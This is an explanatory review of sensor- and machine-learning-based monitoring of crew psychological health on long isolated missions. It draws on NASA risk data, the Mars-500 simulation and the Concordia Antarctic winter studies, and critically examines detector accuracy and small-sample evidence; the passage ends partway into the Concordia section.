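# AI monitoring of crew psychological health on long isolated missions

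## What crew monitoring tries to detect, and how a detector is judged

Crew monitoring is the collection of information about how members of a small, isolated group are sleeping, feeling, thinking and getting along. Doctors and psychologists use it to notice problems early enough to act. These groups live in isolated and confined environments, where a few people stay for weeks or months and cannot leave or receive visitors. Examples include space stations, submarines, and Antarctic bases during a winter-over, a stay through the months when no transport can reach the base. Researchers also run analog missions, in which volunteers live on Earth under some of the conditions of spaceflight.

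Most of what psychologists know about these crews comes from self-report, which is what crew members say about their own state in questionnaires, ratings, diaries or interviews. Researchers have added passive monitoring, which collects data such as movement or voice without asking the person to do anything. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026), for example, studied Antarctic winter teams with wearable sensors. The AI used is mainly machine learning, in which a program learns from past examples which patterns in the data went with a bad night, a low mood or a quarrel. Sensors measure only physical signals such as motion, distance or sound, so researchers have to justify any inference from these to a state of mind such as misery or resentment.

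### Why distance changes the problem

An astronaut on the International Space Station normally has a private psychological conference every two weeks, a confidential talk of at least 15 minutes with a psychologist or psychiatrist on the ground. The flight surgeon, the doctor responsible for the astronaut's health and fitness to fly, holds a separate 15-minute medical conference every week. Station crews can also call family and friends almost whenever they want, and supply ships bring them parcels from home. NASA's evidence report *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* (Dev, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of these measures need real-time communication or resupply.

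A Mars crew could not talk live with a psychologist on Earth or go home early. A radio signal takes up to 22 minutes to travel one way, so a psychologist who asks how someone slept may wait 44 minutes for the answer. The clinician loses the hesitations and follow-up questions that an interview depends on. The delay also rules out quick advice from mission control, the ground team that directs and supports a crew. Treatment would have to come from what is on board. The International Space Station carries two anti-anxiety drugs, two antidepressants, two antipsychotics, sedatives and a physical restraint system.

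Dev and colleagues therefore expect exploration crews to track their own condition and start countermeasures themselves. This is the main argument for automated monitoring, but the tools are not ready. In 2015, NASA's inspector general found that the agency had no validated strategy for reducing any of the behavioural risks of a Mars mission. A decade later, the evidence report's list of knowledge gaps still includes validated thresholds for when a measured change should count as a warning.

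### What has happened so far

NASA scores each health risk from 1 to 5 on likelihood and on consequences. For missions of 30 days to a year in low Earth orbit, the behavioural risk during the mission scores 5 for likelihood, which means more than 10% per person-year (one person in flight for one year), and 2 for consequences. A Mars mission also scores 5 for likelihood, but 3 for consequences.

The flight record looks mild compared with those scores. No NASA astronaut has had a behavioural emergency in flight, and no Shuttle or station crew member has a reported psychiatric disorder from a mission. Lesser symptoms have occurred, but their recorded rates depend heavily on who counted them. Shuttle records from 1981 to 1998 contain 34 behavioural signs and symptoms, mostly anxiety and annoyance, or 2.87 per person-year. Flight surgeons' records for the first 40 station expeditions contain nine,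 or 0.62 per person-year. The lower rate may not mean that station crews were calmer, because it comes from a later reading of medical files, without the psychologists' own records, and because Shuttle flights lasted about two weeks while station missions lasted about six months. Of seven NASA astronauts who flew on the Russian station Mir between 1995 and 1998, two reported depressive symptoms short of a diagnosis.

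More dramatic cases come from outside NASA's career astronauts. In 1985 Taylor Wang, a scientist flying with his own experiment, threatened not to return to Earth after the experiment failed and mission control refused him time to repair it. His crewmates offered to take over some of his work, which freed time for the repair. A Soviet crew came home early in 1976 after complaining of a smell that no other crew detected. Another came home early in 1985 after a cosmonaut reported a prostate infection that doctors later considered partly psychosomatic.

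Rates of illness are more reliable for Antarctic stations because far more people have wintered there. Dev and colleagues cite one study of McMurdo and South Pole stations from 1994 to 1997 that found a 5.2% incidence of psychiatric disorder over a winter of eight and a half months. Another review put mental disorders at 4.5% at three Australian stations and 6.4% at McMurdo. At the South Pole, 2.0% of winterers between 1994 and 2005 had depression that required medication, roughly one person each winter. The stations screen their staff by different rules, so these rates do not apply directly to astronauts.

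The researcher Jack Stuster used polar experience to estimate how many psychological problems would occur on a Mars mission. He assumed that 6% of people per year would develop a problem serious enough for hospital treatment on Earth, which gives 0.893 expected cases for six people over 905 days. The evidence report mistakenly restates this figure as an 89.3% probability. An expected count also includes the possibility of two or more cases, so the chance of at least one is only about 60% if cases arise independently. With a lower rate of 2% during the stay on the surface, the expected count falls to 0.534 and the chance to a little over 40%. Both estimates rest on the guess that polar experience is a good guide to a Mars mission.

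### Four different targets

Words such as "stress" and "behavioural health" cover at least four things that a monitoring system might look for.

Lost sleep is the most tangible problem that crew monitoring tries to detect. It slows reactions and weakens attention, and it can occur even when a person is in an excellent mood. *Spaceflight human optimization and performance* (Dickerson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes sleep loss and disrupted body clocks as the best-established threats to astronaut performance.

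Individual distress means low mood, anxiety, irritability or withdrawal that falls short of an illness. NASA's operational psychologists define an adverse behavioural change as a decline in mood, thinking, morale or dealings with others that harms readiness or performance. An astronaut who is miserable but works well does not meet that definition, so a system built to protect welfare would need a lower threshold.

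Symptoms count as a psychiatric illness only if they meet the criteria of a diagnostic manual. NASA trains crews and flight surgeons to recognise three main types. Delirium is sudden confusion, which can follow an infection, a head injury or too much carbon dioxide in the air. Adjustment disorder is a severe emotional reaction to a major event or change. Neurasthenia is gradual exhaustion under long isolation. Russian space doctors consider it important, but American psychiatry does not recognise it as a separate diagnosis. Because the three have such different causes, an air-quality sensor may be more useful against delirium than any mood scale.

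Conflict involves a pair or a group, and one party may be mission control. A wristband can detect its wearer's poor sleep after an argument, but not the argument itself.

Medical statistics from McMurdo show how easily these targets are confused. Over three years the station's clinicians recorded 15,048 medical encounters and classed 276 of them as psychiatric. More than half of those, 151, concerned disturbed sleep or fatigue, while depression and anxiety together accounted for 50, so the psychiatric total overstates the amount of mental illness.

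### The signals and what they leave to inference

Each common signal needs at least one assumption before it says anything about a mental state, and most need several.

| Signal | What it records | What has to be true for the inference to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Answers about mood, stress or crewmates | People recognise their own state and report it honestly |
| Actigraphy | Movements of a worn sensor, usually on the wrist | Stillness means sleep, and poor sleep has a psychological cause |
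| Psychomotor Vigilance Test | Reaction times and lapses of attention in a short test | Slow responses come from lost sleep, not from boredom or medication |
| Proximity sensor | The times when another such device is near | Being near means interacting, and less contact means withdrawal |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, pace and pauses | The change comes from emotion, not from a cold or background noise |
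| Text | Word choice and length of messages | Writing follows feeling more than workload or audience |
| Video | Facial movements and eyelid closure | Expressions match what the person feels |

Some devices combine several signals. A sociometric badge, for instance, records face-to-face contact, movement and features of the voice.

Questionnaires require the least inference, and for conditions such as low mood there is no obvious substitute for asking. Their weakness is underreporting. Pilots and astronauts who fear losing a flight have reason to report fewer or milder symptoms or conflicts than they have. Dickerson and colleagues point out that periodic tests and questionnaires may also miss small changes that matter only under heavy workload. They find that methods for measuring teams are even less developed, and that researchers usually assess cohesion (how strongly a crew holds together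 socially and in its work) through surveys and debriefings after the event.

Passive signals require no questionnaires during the mission, but researchers must first show that a signal tracks the crew's psychological state, and that usually does require questionnaires. A system called STRESSnet, for example, was used to analyse the language of crews in two NASA analogs, a ground habitat and an undersea station, for signs of emotional and social strain. It could distinguish days of high workload from days of low workload, but high workload does not necessarily mean distress. The findings on emotion were limited because the participants' self-ratings hardly varied, which left little to compare the language with.

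### Measuring a detector

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector flags. If a crew member has ten bad nights and a wristband flags eight of them, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the detector does not flag. If the wristband also flags nine of 90 good nights, its specificity is 90%. A designer can usually raise one measure by moving the alarm threshold, but this lowers the other.

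The AUC (area under the curve) describes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not reflect the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people or days being checked. If the condition is rare, a detector with a respectable AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

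Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, can mislead even more. David Dinges's group at the University of Pennsylvania developed a system that tracks faces on video for signs of stress, fatigue and emotion, and Dev and colleagues give its last published accuracy as 68%. Whether that is good depends on the mix of cases. If a crew is calm on 80% of days, a program that prints "calm" every day is right 80% of the time but misses every day when the crew isn't calm. According to the evidence report, tests in analog missions have not yet established the system's reliability, sensitivity or specificity.

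Errors in the measure that researchers treat as the truth also affect all these figures. A voice program trained to reproduce mood ratings can score well even if people did not report their moods candidly. The score also depends on which data the developers hold back for testing. A program tested on new days from people in its training data may have learned those people's habits, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work on anyone else.

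### Why six people can be a single case

Suppose six people live together for a year and all report low spirits in the eighth month. The cause may be isolation, or it may be something else they all experienced, such as a broken heater, a harsh commander or bad news from the ground. Their diaries contain thousands of daily entries, but they provide only one case for studying how crews behave. Even for studying individuals, they provide fewer than six independent cases, because moods spread and people quarrel.

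In SFINCSS, a Russian-led simulation, one group's efficiency on a computer task that required the whole team to coordinate fell sharply early on, then recovered steadily. The fall came around the time of a New Year's Eve incident between a woman in the group and a member of another crew. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (Bell, Brown and Mitchell, 2019) compares this group with four other simulation teams, of which three stayed fairly steady and one declined throughout. A researcher who saw only the SFINCSS group might have concluded that teams falter early in a mission and then adapt.

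Their systematic review of research up to November 2016 shows how rarely such comparisons are possible. Only 11 of its 72 sources on teams that lived and worked together had the five or more teams that the reviewers required for a team-level statistic. For Antarctic stations, the reviewers estimated the correlation between cohesion and performance at −0.10, with a 95% credible interval from −0.46 to 0.28, so the true relationship could be clearly negative, absent or moderately positive. The correlation was positive among firefighters and special operations teams, who are not isolated in the same way. Even if a badge detected falling cohesion perfectly, mission control would therefore not know whether to expect worse work.

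### Conflict and the third quarter

Conflict showed no consistent trend over time in the same review. Some teams reported it early and others late, and some varied far more than others from month to month. By 40% of the way through the mission, which in these data meant at least 90 days, every team compared had reported at least one conflict. This finding is limited because the comparable counts come from only two sources and include disputes with mission control. If the finding holds, a program that predicts only that a crew will have a conflict will always be correct but won't be useful, because the crew or its psychologist needs to know when the conflict will happen, who will be involved and how serious it will be.

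One long-standing idea is that mood and morale reach a low point at a predictable stage of a mission. Smith and Sandal (2017) trace it to a 1984 review of groups in extreme environments, which suggested such a pattern. Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning later named it the third-quarter phenomenon, in which discomfort peaks after the midpoint, when the hardest part seems to be over but the end is still far off. Planners like the idea because it would let them schedule extra support in advance.

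Evidence for the third-quarter phenomenon is mixed. In private journals from the space station, morale tended to dip in the third quarter and recover in the fourth. Bell and colleagues found that negative mood rose in the third quarter in three of seven teams, and a second mood scale showed no clear third-quarter pattern. The two teams that spent a year or more in isolation both had a spike in disturbed mood at around one year, which suggests that elapsed time may matter as well as the fraction of the mission completed. A review of Antarctic evidence, *The third-quarter phenomenon in Antarctic personnel*, proposes a looser version in which discomfort often occurs at some point in the second half and may last into the final quarter. Milanov et al. (2026) still make the stronger claim, listing the phenomenon among recurrent patterns and describing it as a dip at the midpoint.

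The definition is so loose that almost any bad month after the middle of a mission can count as confirmation. The hypothesis is still useful as a minimum standard for monitoring systems. Predicting low morale from the date alone is free and doesn't invade anyone's privacy, so a system said to predict low morale should be more accurate than that.

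## Mars-500: six men confined for 520 days

Mars-500 was a series of three simulated spaceflights at the Institute for Biomedical Problems of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. The first lasted 14 days and the second 105. For the third, six men entered connected, sealed chambers on 3 June 2010. They came out on 4 November 2011, after 520 days, a standard length for a round trip to Mars. The longest earlier simulation had held a full crew for 240 days.

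Three of the men were Russian, two were European and one was Chinese. They were between 27 and 38 years old, had backgrounds in fields such as engineering and medicine, and trained together beforehand. They lived in 550 cubic metres with no daylight and a limited supply of food and water. Halfway through, they simulated 30 days at Mars, and three of them walked on a mock Martian surface. For most of the mission, the organisers delayed every message between the crew and mission control by up to 12 minutes each way. The chambers could not reproduce weightlessness, radiation or mortal danger, and the men were free to quit, although none did.

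The mission included about 90 experiments, so different research groups applied questionnaires, wristbands, radio sensors, cameras and message analysis to the same six people. That makes Mars-500 unusually useful for comparing detection methods, although it had only one crew.

### What the men filled in and wore

In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) combined weekly self-report with continuous actigraphy. Each week the men completed the Beck Depression Inventory, a list of symptoms graded by severity. The researchers removed one of its usual 21 items, on suicidal thoughts, for reasons of cultural sensitivity. The men also rated 37 adjectives describing their mood, and marked their stress, tiredness and sleep quality on 100-millimetre lines. A conflict questionnaire asked whether they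 had clashed with a crewmate or with mission control in the past seven days, but they did not have to say with whom.

One day a week, each man took a three-minute reaction test, the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, in the morning and evening. He also wore a wristband that recorded his movements every minute. The crew completed every questionnaire and reaction test for 74 weeks, and the wristbands produced valid data for 98.0% of the mission.

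The wristband results appeared first, in *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep* by Basner, Dinges and colleagues. In a validation study, the wristband correctly identified 97.0% of sleep and 96.2% of wakefulness, but it overestimated sleep by about 26 minutes a day. The sleep times below are not corrected for this overestimate.

In the two weeks before the hatch closed, each man also took a 16-item true-or-false test of social desirability bias, the tendency to describe oneself more favourably than is accurate. The results gave the researchers a rough idea of how far to trust the later questionnaires.

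### Six different reactions

The results for each man look quite different from the crew's averages, which suggest an easy mission. On scales from 0 to 100, the mean depression score was 2.2 and the mean stress rating was 14.3. Basner and colleagues labelled the men a to f at random to protect their identities.

| Crew member | Social desirability | Depression | Stress | Poor sleep quality | Sleep pattern on the wristband |
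|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 81 | 0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | Night sleep plus a daytime nap |
| b | 69 | 0 | 0.3 | 12.3 | Cycle of about 25 hours |
| c | 56 | 0 | 21.5 | 22.2 | Regular nights |
| d | 56 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 5.4 | Regular nights |
| e | 25 | 12.1 | 31.1 | 41.1 | Regular nights |
| f | 81 | 0.5 | 31.5 | 47.3 | Regular but short nights |

Crew member e reported depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks. His symptoms fell short of clinical depression in most of these weeks, but his score reached the mild range in seven weeks and the moderate range in one. His most common complaints were changes in sleep, feelings of being punished, tiredness, guilt and loss of pleasure. The crew's average depression score roughly doubled in the second half of the mission. The increase was statistically significant, but it came largely from crew member e, and most of the crew reported no such increase.

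Crew member f had increasing trouble falling asleep. He averaged 6.54 hours of sleep a day, the least of the six, and was the only one who slept less as the mission went on. He made 64% of the crew's lapses on the reaction test and 48% of its false starts. He also appeared in most of the test videos that showed sleepiness. His wristband data, reaction times, face and own ratings all indicated lost sleep, making this the most convincing detection of any problem in Mars-500.

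Crew members a and b stopped keeping the same hours as the others. Crew member a slept at night but also napped during the day, and his daytime sleep increased by about half in the second part of the mission. Crew member b lived on a cycle of 24.98 hours, so he went to bed about an hour later each day. For 20.1% of the mission, these two were asleep while the rest were awake, or the reverse. On a real spacecraft, this would make it harder to schedule work that needs the whole crew.

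Basner and colleagues count c and d as the two men who showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress. That description is generous to c, whose average tiredness was 41.8, almost the same as f's 42.3.

The differences between the men were fairly stable and accounted, on average, for 55% of the variation in the self-report scores. An alarm with one threshold for the whole crew would therefore have gone off repeatedly for e and f and hardly ever for a and b. Comparing each man with his own past would work better, provided that his baseline was recorded before the mission. In the first month, b was already falling asleep 3 hours and 22 minutes later than he had before confinement, and a almost two hours later. A baseline recorded during that month would have made these delays look normal.

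### Where the questionnaires and the wristbands disagreed

Crew members a, b and c reported no symptoms on the depression inventory, marking zero on all 20 items in all 74 weeks. Two of them had the most unusual sleep patterns in the crew, although one of the items covers changes in sleep patterns.

A psychologist who relied on the inventory would have missed a problem that affected the whole crew's timetable. The two men may not have hidden anything, though. The inventory covers the past week, and a man who has lived on a 25-hour cycle for months may notice no recent change. Both men rated their sleep as good, and unusual hours are not in themselves a sign of depression.

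Conversely, only the questionnaires identified crew member e as the man with depressive symptoms. His wristband data showed a regular 24-hour rhythm and an average of more than seven hours of sleep, and nothing in those results singled him out.

He may have been unusually willing to report symptoms. He scored 25 out of 100 for social desirability, while the others scored between 56 and 81, so Basner and colleagues leave open whether he was the only man with symptoms or only the one who admitted them. They say cultural differences could also have influenced the answers.

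The evidence for this explanation is weak. Even if social desirability had nothing to do with depression scores, the man with the lowest score on one would have the highest score on the other by chance in one crew out of six. The stress ratings also contradict the explanation. Crew members a and f both scored 81 for social desirability, but a's average stress rating was zero, while f gave the highest ratings in the crew. A high social desirability score before the mission therefore did not predict who would stay silent during it.

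Even f's answers were not entirely consistent. His average of 0.5 on the depression inventory corresponds to about a third of a point per week, out of a possible 60. The inventory includes items on tiredness and disturbed sleep, and he complained of both on the other scales. He may have considered his insomnia too familiar to count as a change. He may also have found it easier to admit to stress and bad nights than to tick boxes on a depression test. Either explanation would fit the data.

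### What six people can show

Crew member b reported no depressive symptoms on the questionnaire even though his body clock was badly displaced, while e had depressive symptoms despite sleeping regularly. A monitoring system that uses only one of these methods can therefore miss people, and one case of each kind is enough to establish that without a larger sample.

One of the six men had marked depressive symptoms, but a crew of six is too small to show how often this happens. Even if the men are treated as independent cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from less than 1% to about 64%. The crew was also all male, and each space agency had screened its own candidates, so the result may not apply to other crews.

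The stage of the mission did not reliably predict this crew's mood either. Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect in any of their psychological or behavioural measures. *During the Long Way to Mars* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2014) did report a pattern similar to the third-quarter phenomenon in the same six men. On a longer version of the mood questionnaire, given eight times, the crew's overall mood was worst and their vigour lowest on day 366. However, the change in overall mood was not statistically significant, and day 366 fell just after a full year of confinement, so elapsed time could explain the low point equally well.

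Wang and colleagues also took blood samples. Noradrenaline, a hormone involved in the stress response, rose from about 506 picograms per millilitre on day 168 to 873 on day 300. But higher levels were associated with both worse overall mood and greater vigour, which makes the hormone hard to use as an indicator of distress.

### Conflicts with mission control

Over the whole mission, the crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight among themselves. Two men reported 85% of the total, with crew member e reporting 51% and f 34%.

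These figures count weekly reports, not separate quarrels. A dispute that lasted three weeks could appear three times, and two men who mentioned the same argument would add two to the total. The concentration of reports in e and f could mean that they quarrelled more, took disagreements harder, or were more willing to report them. The other men may also have found it easier to complain about controllers than about someone they lived with. The ratio of 41 to 8 is therefore good evidence of friction with mission control but weaker evidence of harmony among the crew.

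Conflicts with mission control peaked around the simulated landing, a finding that has some independent support. Dmitry Shved and colleagues (2013), whom Basner and colleagues cite, analyzed the crew's messages and found that both the amount of communication and the number of negative or critical statements rose during the landing period. The extra communication may explain part of the peak, because it gave both sides more occasions to disagree. An alarm would therefore have to take the mission's schedule into account.

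### Measuring time spent together

Questionnaires about crewmates are awkward to answer and quickly become repetitive. Johannes, Sitev and colleagues (2015), in *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*, tested an alternative that required no answers. On Tuesdays and Fridays, each man carried a 70-gram proximity sensor, usually in his trouser pocket. It exchanged radio signals every five seconds with other sensors up to five metres away. Six more sensors in fixed positions in the main rooms recorded where the men were.

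The researchers summarised each day in a crew relation time index:

Index = total pair time ÷ (T × N(N−1)/2)

T is the length of the recording, N is the number of people, and N(N−1)/2 is the number of possible pairs, which is 15 for a crew of six. Pair time adds up the time each pair spent near each other, so two men together for an hour contribute one pair-hour, and three men contribute three. Over six hours, the maximum is 6 × 15 = 90 pair-hours, so if the sensors record 9 pair-hours, the index is 9 ÷ 90 = 0.10. The index would be 1 if all six stayed together the whole time and 0 if nobody met.

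Very different crews can have the same index value. The total is 9 pair-hours if three friends spend three hours together while the others sit alone, and also if each of the six men spends 36 minutes with every crewmate. Johannes and colleagues wanted above all to prevent individual crew members from becoming isolated, and the times for each pair are more useful for that than the index.

#### Did the sensors work?

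The system located people well. The researchers compared one day of recordings, day 475, with the chamber's security video. Whenever a man appeared on camera, they checked whether the sensor in that room had registered him. It had in 261 of 272 cases, a sensitivity of 96%. The comparison does not show how often a sensor registered someone who was not there, and it did not test whether the system could detect that two men were together. Ten of the 11 misses came after 14:18, when the men moved around more, which was also the part of the day most informative about their relationships.

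Only 89 of the 132 planned measurement days produced complete daytime data, mainly because the crew had not charged the sensors enough. Radio signals caused less trouble than batteries. The system was described as unobtrusive, but it depended on the crew to keep the sensors charged.

It is much less certain that time together measured personal closeness. Each month, another research group asked the men whom they would choose for their next mission and for their next holiday. Johannes and colleagues compared these choices with the sensor data from nearby days. They found no significant correlations when they used the whole day, but some appeared when they used only afternoons and periods in which the wristbands showed that the men were active. This restriction is sensible because the work schedule largely determined who met whom in the morning. But since the correlations appeared only after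 the data were restricted, they need to be tested on another crew.

With the filter, 37 of 152 correlations were significant, or 24%. (The paper's table shows 36 of 162, or 22%.) Chance alone would produce about eight. The excess suggests a real connection, although the comparisons overlap heavily and so are not 152 separate tests. In the table, 20 of the significant results concern holidays and 16 concern the next mission, so the sensor data hardly distinguished liking someone from wanting to work with him.

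The paper's abstract gives a more favourable picture than its results. It reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.66 between the sensor data and an analysis of the crew's behaviour at breakfast. In the text, the index correlates at only 0.32 with the number of interactions at breakfast and at 0.23 with their duration. A correlation of 0.66 means one measure accounts for 44% of the variation in the other, while 0.32 means about 10%. The correlation between an individual's time near others and his interaction at breakfast was significant for only three of the men, and never exceeded 0.17. The researchers also filled the gaps between fortnightly videos with interpolated daily values, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than the number of real observations justifies.

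A proximity sensor alone would have made crew member a look better connected than his crewmates' answers did. Johannes and colleagues, who used the same letters for the men as Basner's group, name a and d among the pairs that spent relatively large amounts of time together. But when Basner and colleagues asked each man after the mission to name the two crewmates he communicated with most, nobody named a. Each man could name only two, so d may have talked more with two others.

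#### Trends and forecasts

The index, which was based on meetings between crew members, fell moderately during the mission. The crew may have been drifting apart, but changes in sleep would also have lowered the index by reducing the time crew members were awake together. The men slept about 35 minutes more per day in the last quarter than in the first, and two of them often slept at different times from the rest.

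Johannes and colleagues also tried to predict the index with an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that extends the recent pattern of a series into the future. They trained it on the data up to day 470, when the index was at its lowest in more than 100 days. The model predicted a recovery, and its predictions stayed close to the observed values for three to four days.

This was one forecast from a starting point the researchers picked. An unusually low value in a fluctuating series tends to be followed by a higher one, so a prediction of recovery was fairly likely to be right. The sensors ran only twice a week, so three or four days contained one or two new measurements. The model predicted how much time people would spend near each other, and nobody tested whether it could predict a conflict. The result is best regarded as a demonstration that such forecasts can be computed.

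Complex models can be unstable with so few people. In another analysis, researchers used a network model to test whether the Russian hosts and their foreign guests formed separate groups on day 15. When they ran it twice on the same data, one run found an overwhelmingly significant difference and the other found none.

### Breakfast on camera

In *The Mars-500 crew in daily life activities* (Tafforin, 2012), Carole Tafforin, a researcher in human ethology, scored videos of the crew at breakfast every two weeks and in a group discussion every month. She counted glances, gestures, facial expressions, conversation and "collateral" acts, which are small movements without an obvious purpose, such as rubbing the eyes. She found a limited range of expression and a high level of collateral acts.

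A later paper from her research group, *A Diversity–Distraction–Dependency System as a Positive Human Factor in Crews’ Interplanetary Missions* (2024), treats these small movements as signs of stress, fatigue or discomfort. They made up 13% of observed behaviour at breakfast in Mars-500, compared with 10% in a 120-day simulation and 7% in a 240-day simulation in the same facility. The paper concludes that the longest mission appeared to be the most stressful, but the figures do not rise steadily with duration. The two later crews also included women and had different mixes of nationalities. With only one crew for each duration, the effects of mission length and crew composition cannot be separated. Some movements, such as rubbing the eyes at breakfast, may also be due to having just woken up.

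Comparing the videos with psychological tests gave more specific results. In *Correlation of etho-social and psycho-social data from “Mars-500” interplanetary simulation*, Tafforin, Vinokhodova and colleagues (2014) found that men with higher anxiety talked less with their crewmates, while men the others preferred as companions talked more. Talking less might therefore be a useful warning sign. However, the researchers measured anxiety with a test that infers it from a person's choice of colours, so the finding depends on how accurate that test is. They concluded that interpreting video correctly requires conventional psychological tests.

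### What the crew told the ground

Once the communication delay began, the crew could no longer telephone mission control. Gushin, Shved and colleagues (2012), in *Crew-MC interaction during communication delay in MARS-500*, describe how recorded video messages became the main channel. The men found video faster than writing and used it to show equipment and express negative feelings. They preferred email for family and friends because it was more private. The official messages were therefore the easiest for researchers to study, but the crew's more personal communication was in their emails.

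Over time, the crew told mission control less about its needs and problems and made more decisions on its own. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) call this "detachment" in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* and report that it sometimes left mission control without the information it needed to give practical advice. Mistrust grew on both sides as each began to act on assumptions about the other.

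Fewer messages do not necessarily mean that a crew is unhappy. The men had also learned to solve problems without help. Supolkina and colleagues observed a similar decline in a later 120-day simulation, SIRIUS-19, with three women and three men. Its crew sent 200 video messages in the first week and only 115 to 120 per week near the end. Meanwhile, the crew's cohesion, measured by members' choices of partners on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.67 at work but fell from 0.78 to 0.56 in leisure time. An automated count of messages would not have shown whether the decline reflected growing competence, better teamwork or a less sociable crew.

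The decline also makes the conflict figures harder to interpret. The men reported 23 conflicts with mission control in the first half of the mission and 12 in the second. Relations may have improved, or the men may have had fewer arguments because they were telling mission control less.

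## Concordia Station: proximity sensors through the Antarctic winter

The Mars-500 researchers could measure how long crew members spent near each other but could not tell what that time meant. Two studies published in 2026 examined this question at Concordia, a French-Italian research station in Antarctica. One treats time together as a sign of a cohesive crew. In the other, people reported more suspicion and conflict during periods when they had more contact with their crewmates.

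Concordia stands about 3,200 metres above sea level, 950 kilometres from the nearest coast and 560 kilometres from the nearest other station. Nobody can reach it between mid-February and mid-November. The air is thin, and the temperature outside can drop to −80°C. In 2009 the sun stayed below the horizon from 4 May to 10 August, according to *Chronic Artificial Blue-Enriched White Light Is an Effective Countermeasure* (Najjar, Wolf and colleagues, 2014). A winter crew usually has 12 to 15 members. They sleep in individual rooms in a quiet tower and walk through an enclosed passage to a noisier one with the canteen, gym and social rooms.

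Research on the Concordia crew has to fit around their jobs. The European Space Agency sends a doctor to run its experiments, but each crew member can spend no more than two hours a week on them. With about eight experiments each winter, that leaves 15 minutes a week per project, so a sensor that doesn't require the crew to answer questions is attractive.

### What earlier winters showed

*Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) covers two earlier Concordia crews, 27 people in all. Participants filled in monthly questionnaires about their mood and coping, and kept a sleep diary for one week a month. The researchers expected people to feel worse in midwinter, tackle fewer problems directly and avoid more of them, but all four kinds of coping declined, including avoidance. People also reported less enthusiasm and energy, then recovered before the winter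 ended. Sleep quality gradually declined.

Negative mood stayed low throughout. Sandal and colleagues suggest that the crews had entered a "psychological hibernation", a flat, disengaged state that may help people endure the winter. They also suggest that participants may have been unwilling to report distress. In either case, a questionnaire covering only distress would have shown nothing unusual while people's energy and effort fell.

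The low point came in the darkest months, around the start of the third quarter, so data from these crews cannot separate the effect of darkness from that of elapsed time. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance* (2022) offers some evidence for elapsed time. Antarctic staff who had already spent the summer on station reported worse mood and more fatigue than colleagues who arrived at the start of winter, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their jobs. Scores for depression, stress and anger were also worse late in winter than at its start, so negative mood does not always stay stable.

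The same research found that people slept out of step with their body clocks on almost a fifth of occasions, and lost more than an hour of sleep when they did. Findings conflict on total sleep time. *Exercise and physiological monitoring in isolated, confined and extreme environments*, a scoping review, reports longer sleep in winter at several stations. But *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* (2020) reports that sleep time fell steadily through the year among 63 people at Germany's Neumayer station and did not change among 17 people at China's Zhongshan station. At Neumayer, people spent the most time in bed in midwinter even though they were sleeping less than before. A wristband that counts lying still as sleep could therefore show sleep increasing when it was actually falling.

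Concordia may be a particularly hard place to sleep, probably because of the altitude. *Living on the edge* drew on 24 interviews with people who had lived in Antarctica or in simulated Mars habitats, or had gone on a polar trek. All described effects on their daily functioning, and the worst sleep complaints came from Concordia.

Withdrawal from other people is harder to interpret than poor sleep. Lawrence Palinkas, an anthropologist who studied Antarctic crews, reported in 1992 that people wanted time alone to escape gossip and the lack of privacy, and that most spent much of their leisure time by themselves. But too much isolation without support harmed them. If proximity sensors show that someone is alone more often, that person could be coping sensibly or starting to have a problem.

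### Wristbands as a measure of cohesion

*Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion* (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Concordia crews of 2015 and 2016. Mathias Basner had also led the wristband research in Mars-500. The Concordia wristbands combined actigraphy with a Bluetooth radio, and once a minute each one logged the other wristbands it could detect. The manufacturer gives their indoor range as 10 to 20 metres. The researchers found that signal strength was a poor guide to distance, so they recorded only whether two wristbands had detected each other.

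All 25 crew members took part. The researchers excluded two people from 2015 who wore the wristband for less than half of the daytime, and two from 2016 who stopped wearing it after four months. That left 21 people in two crews.

For each person, the researchers calculated a measure they called togetherness:

Togetherness = actual contacts ÷ possible contacts

A contact counts as possible only when both people are awake and their wristbands can detect each other. In a group of ten, each person has nine possible partners, so someone who is always near three of them scores 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. The score runs from 0 to 1, like the crew relation time index from Mars-500, but it describes one person instead of the whole crew, and the wristbands recorded every day.

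Crew members differed widely in how much time they spent close to others. In 2015, the closest pair spent 37.2% of their possible time near each other and the most distant pair 7.9%. In 2016, the figures were 36.2% and 8.7%. Two members of the 2015 crew spent more than three-quarters of their time with nobody in range.

The researchers also used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of people who tended to be near each other and to separate these cliques from a general tendency to mix with the whole crew. General mixing accounted for 57% of the shared pattern in 2015 and 51% in 2016. In both crews, cohesion appeared lower in the second half of the winter.

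The difference between the years is much less certain than the decline within them. In 2015 a wristband could either send or receive, and the doctor switched its mode each week, so it missed any crewmate whose wristband was in the same mode. The 2015 crew appears more cohesive in the factor analysis, but its members were also recorded as alone 62.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% in 2016. Basner and colleagues say that the two doctors also considered the 2015 crew more cohesive, but advise caution in comparing the years.

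#### The crew member who withdrew

Crew member 4 of the 2015 crew spent an average amount of time near others for the first three months, then clearly less. Basner and colleagues argue that on a Mars mission, mission control could have noticed the change and acted early.

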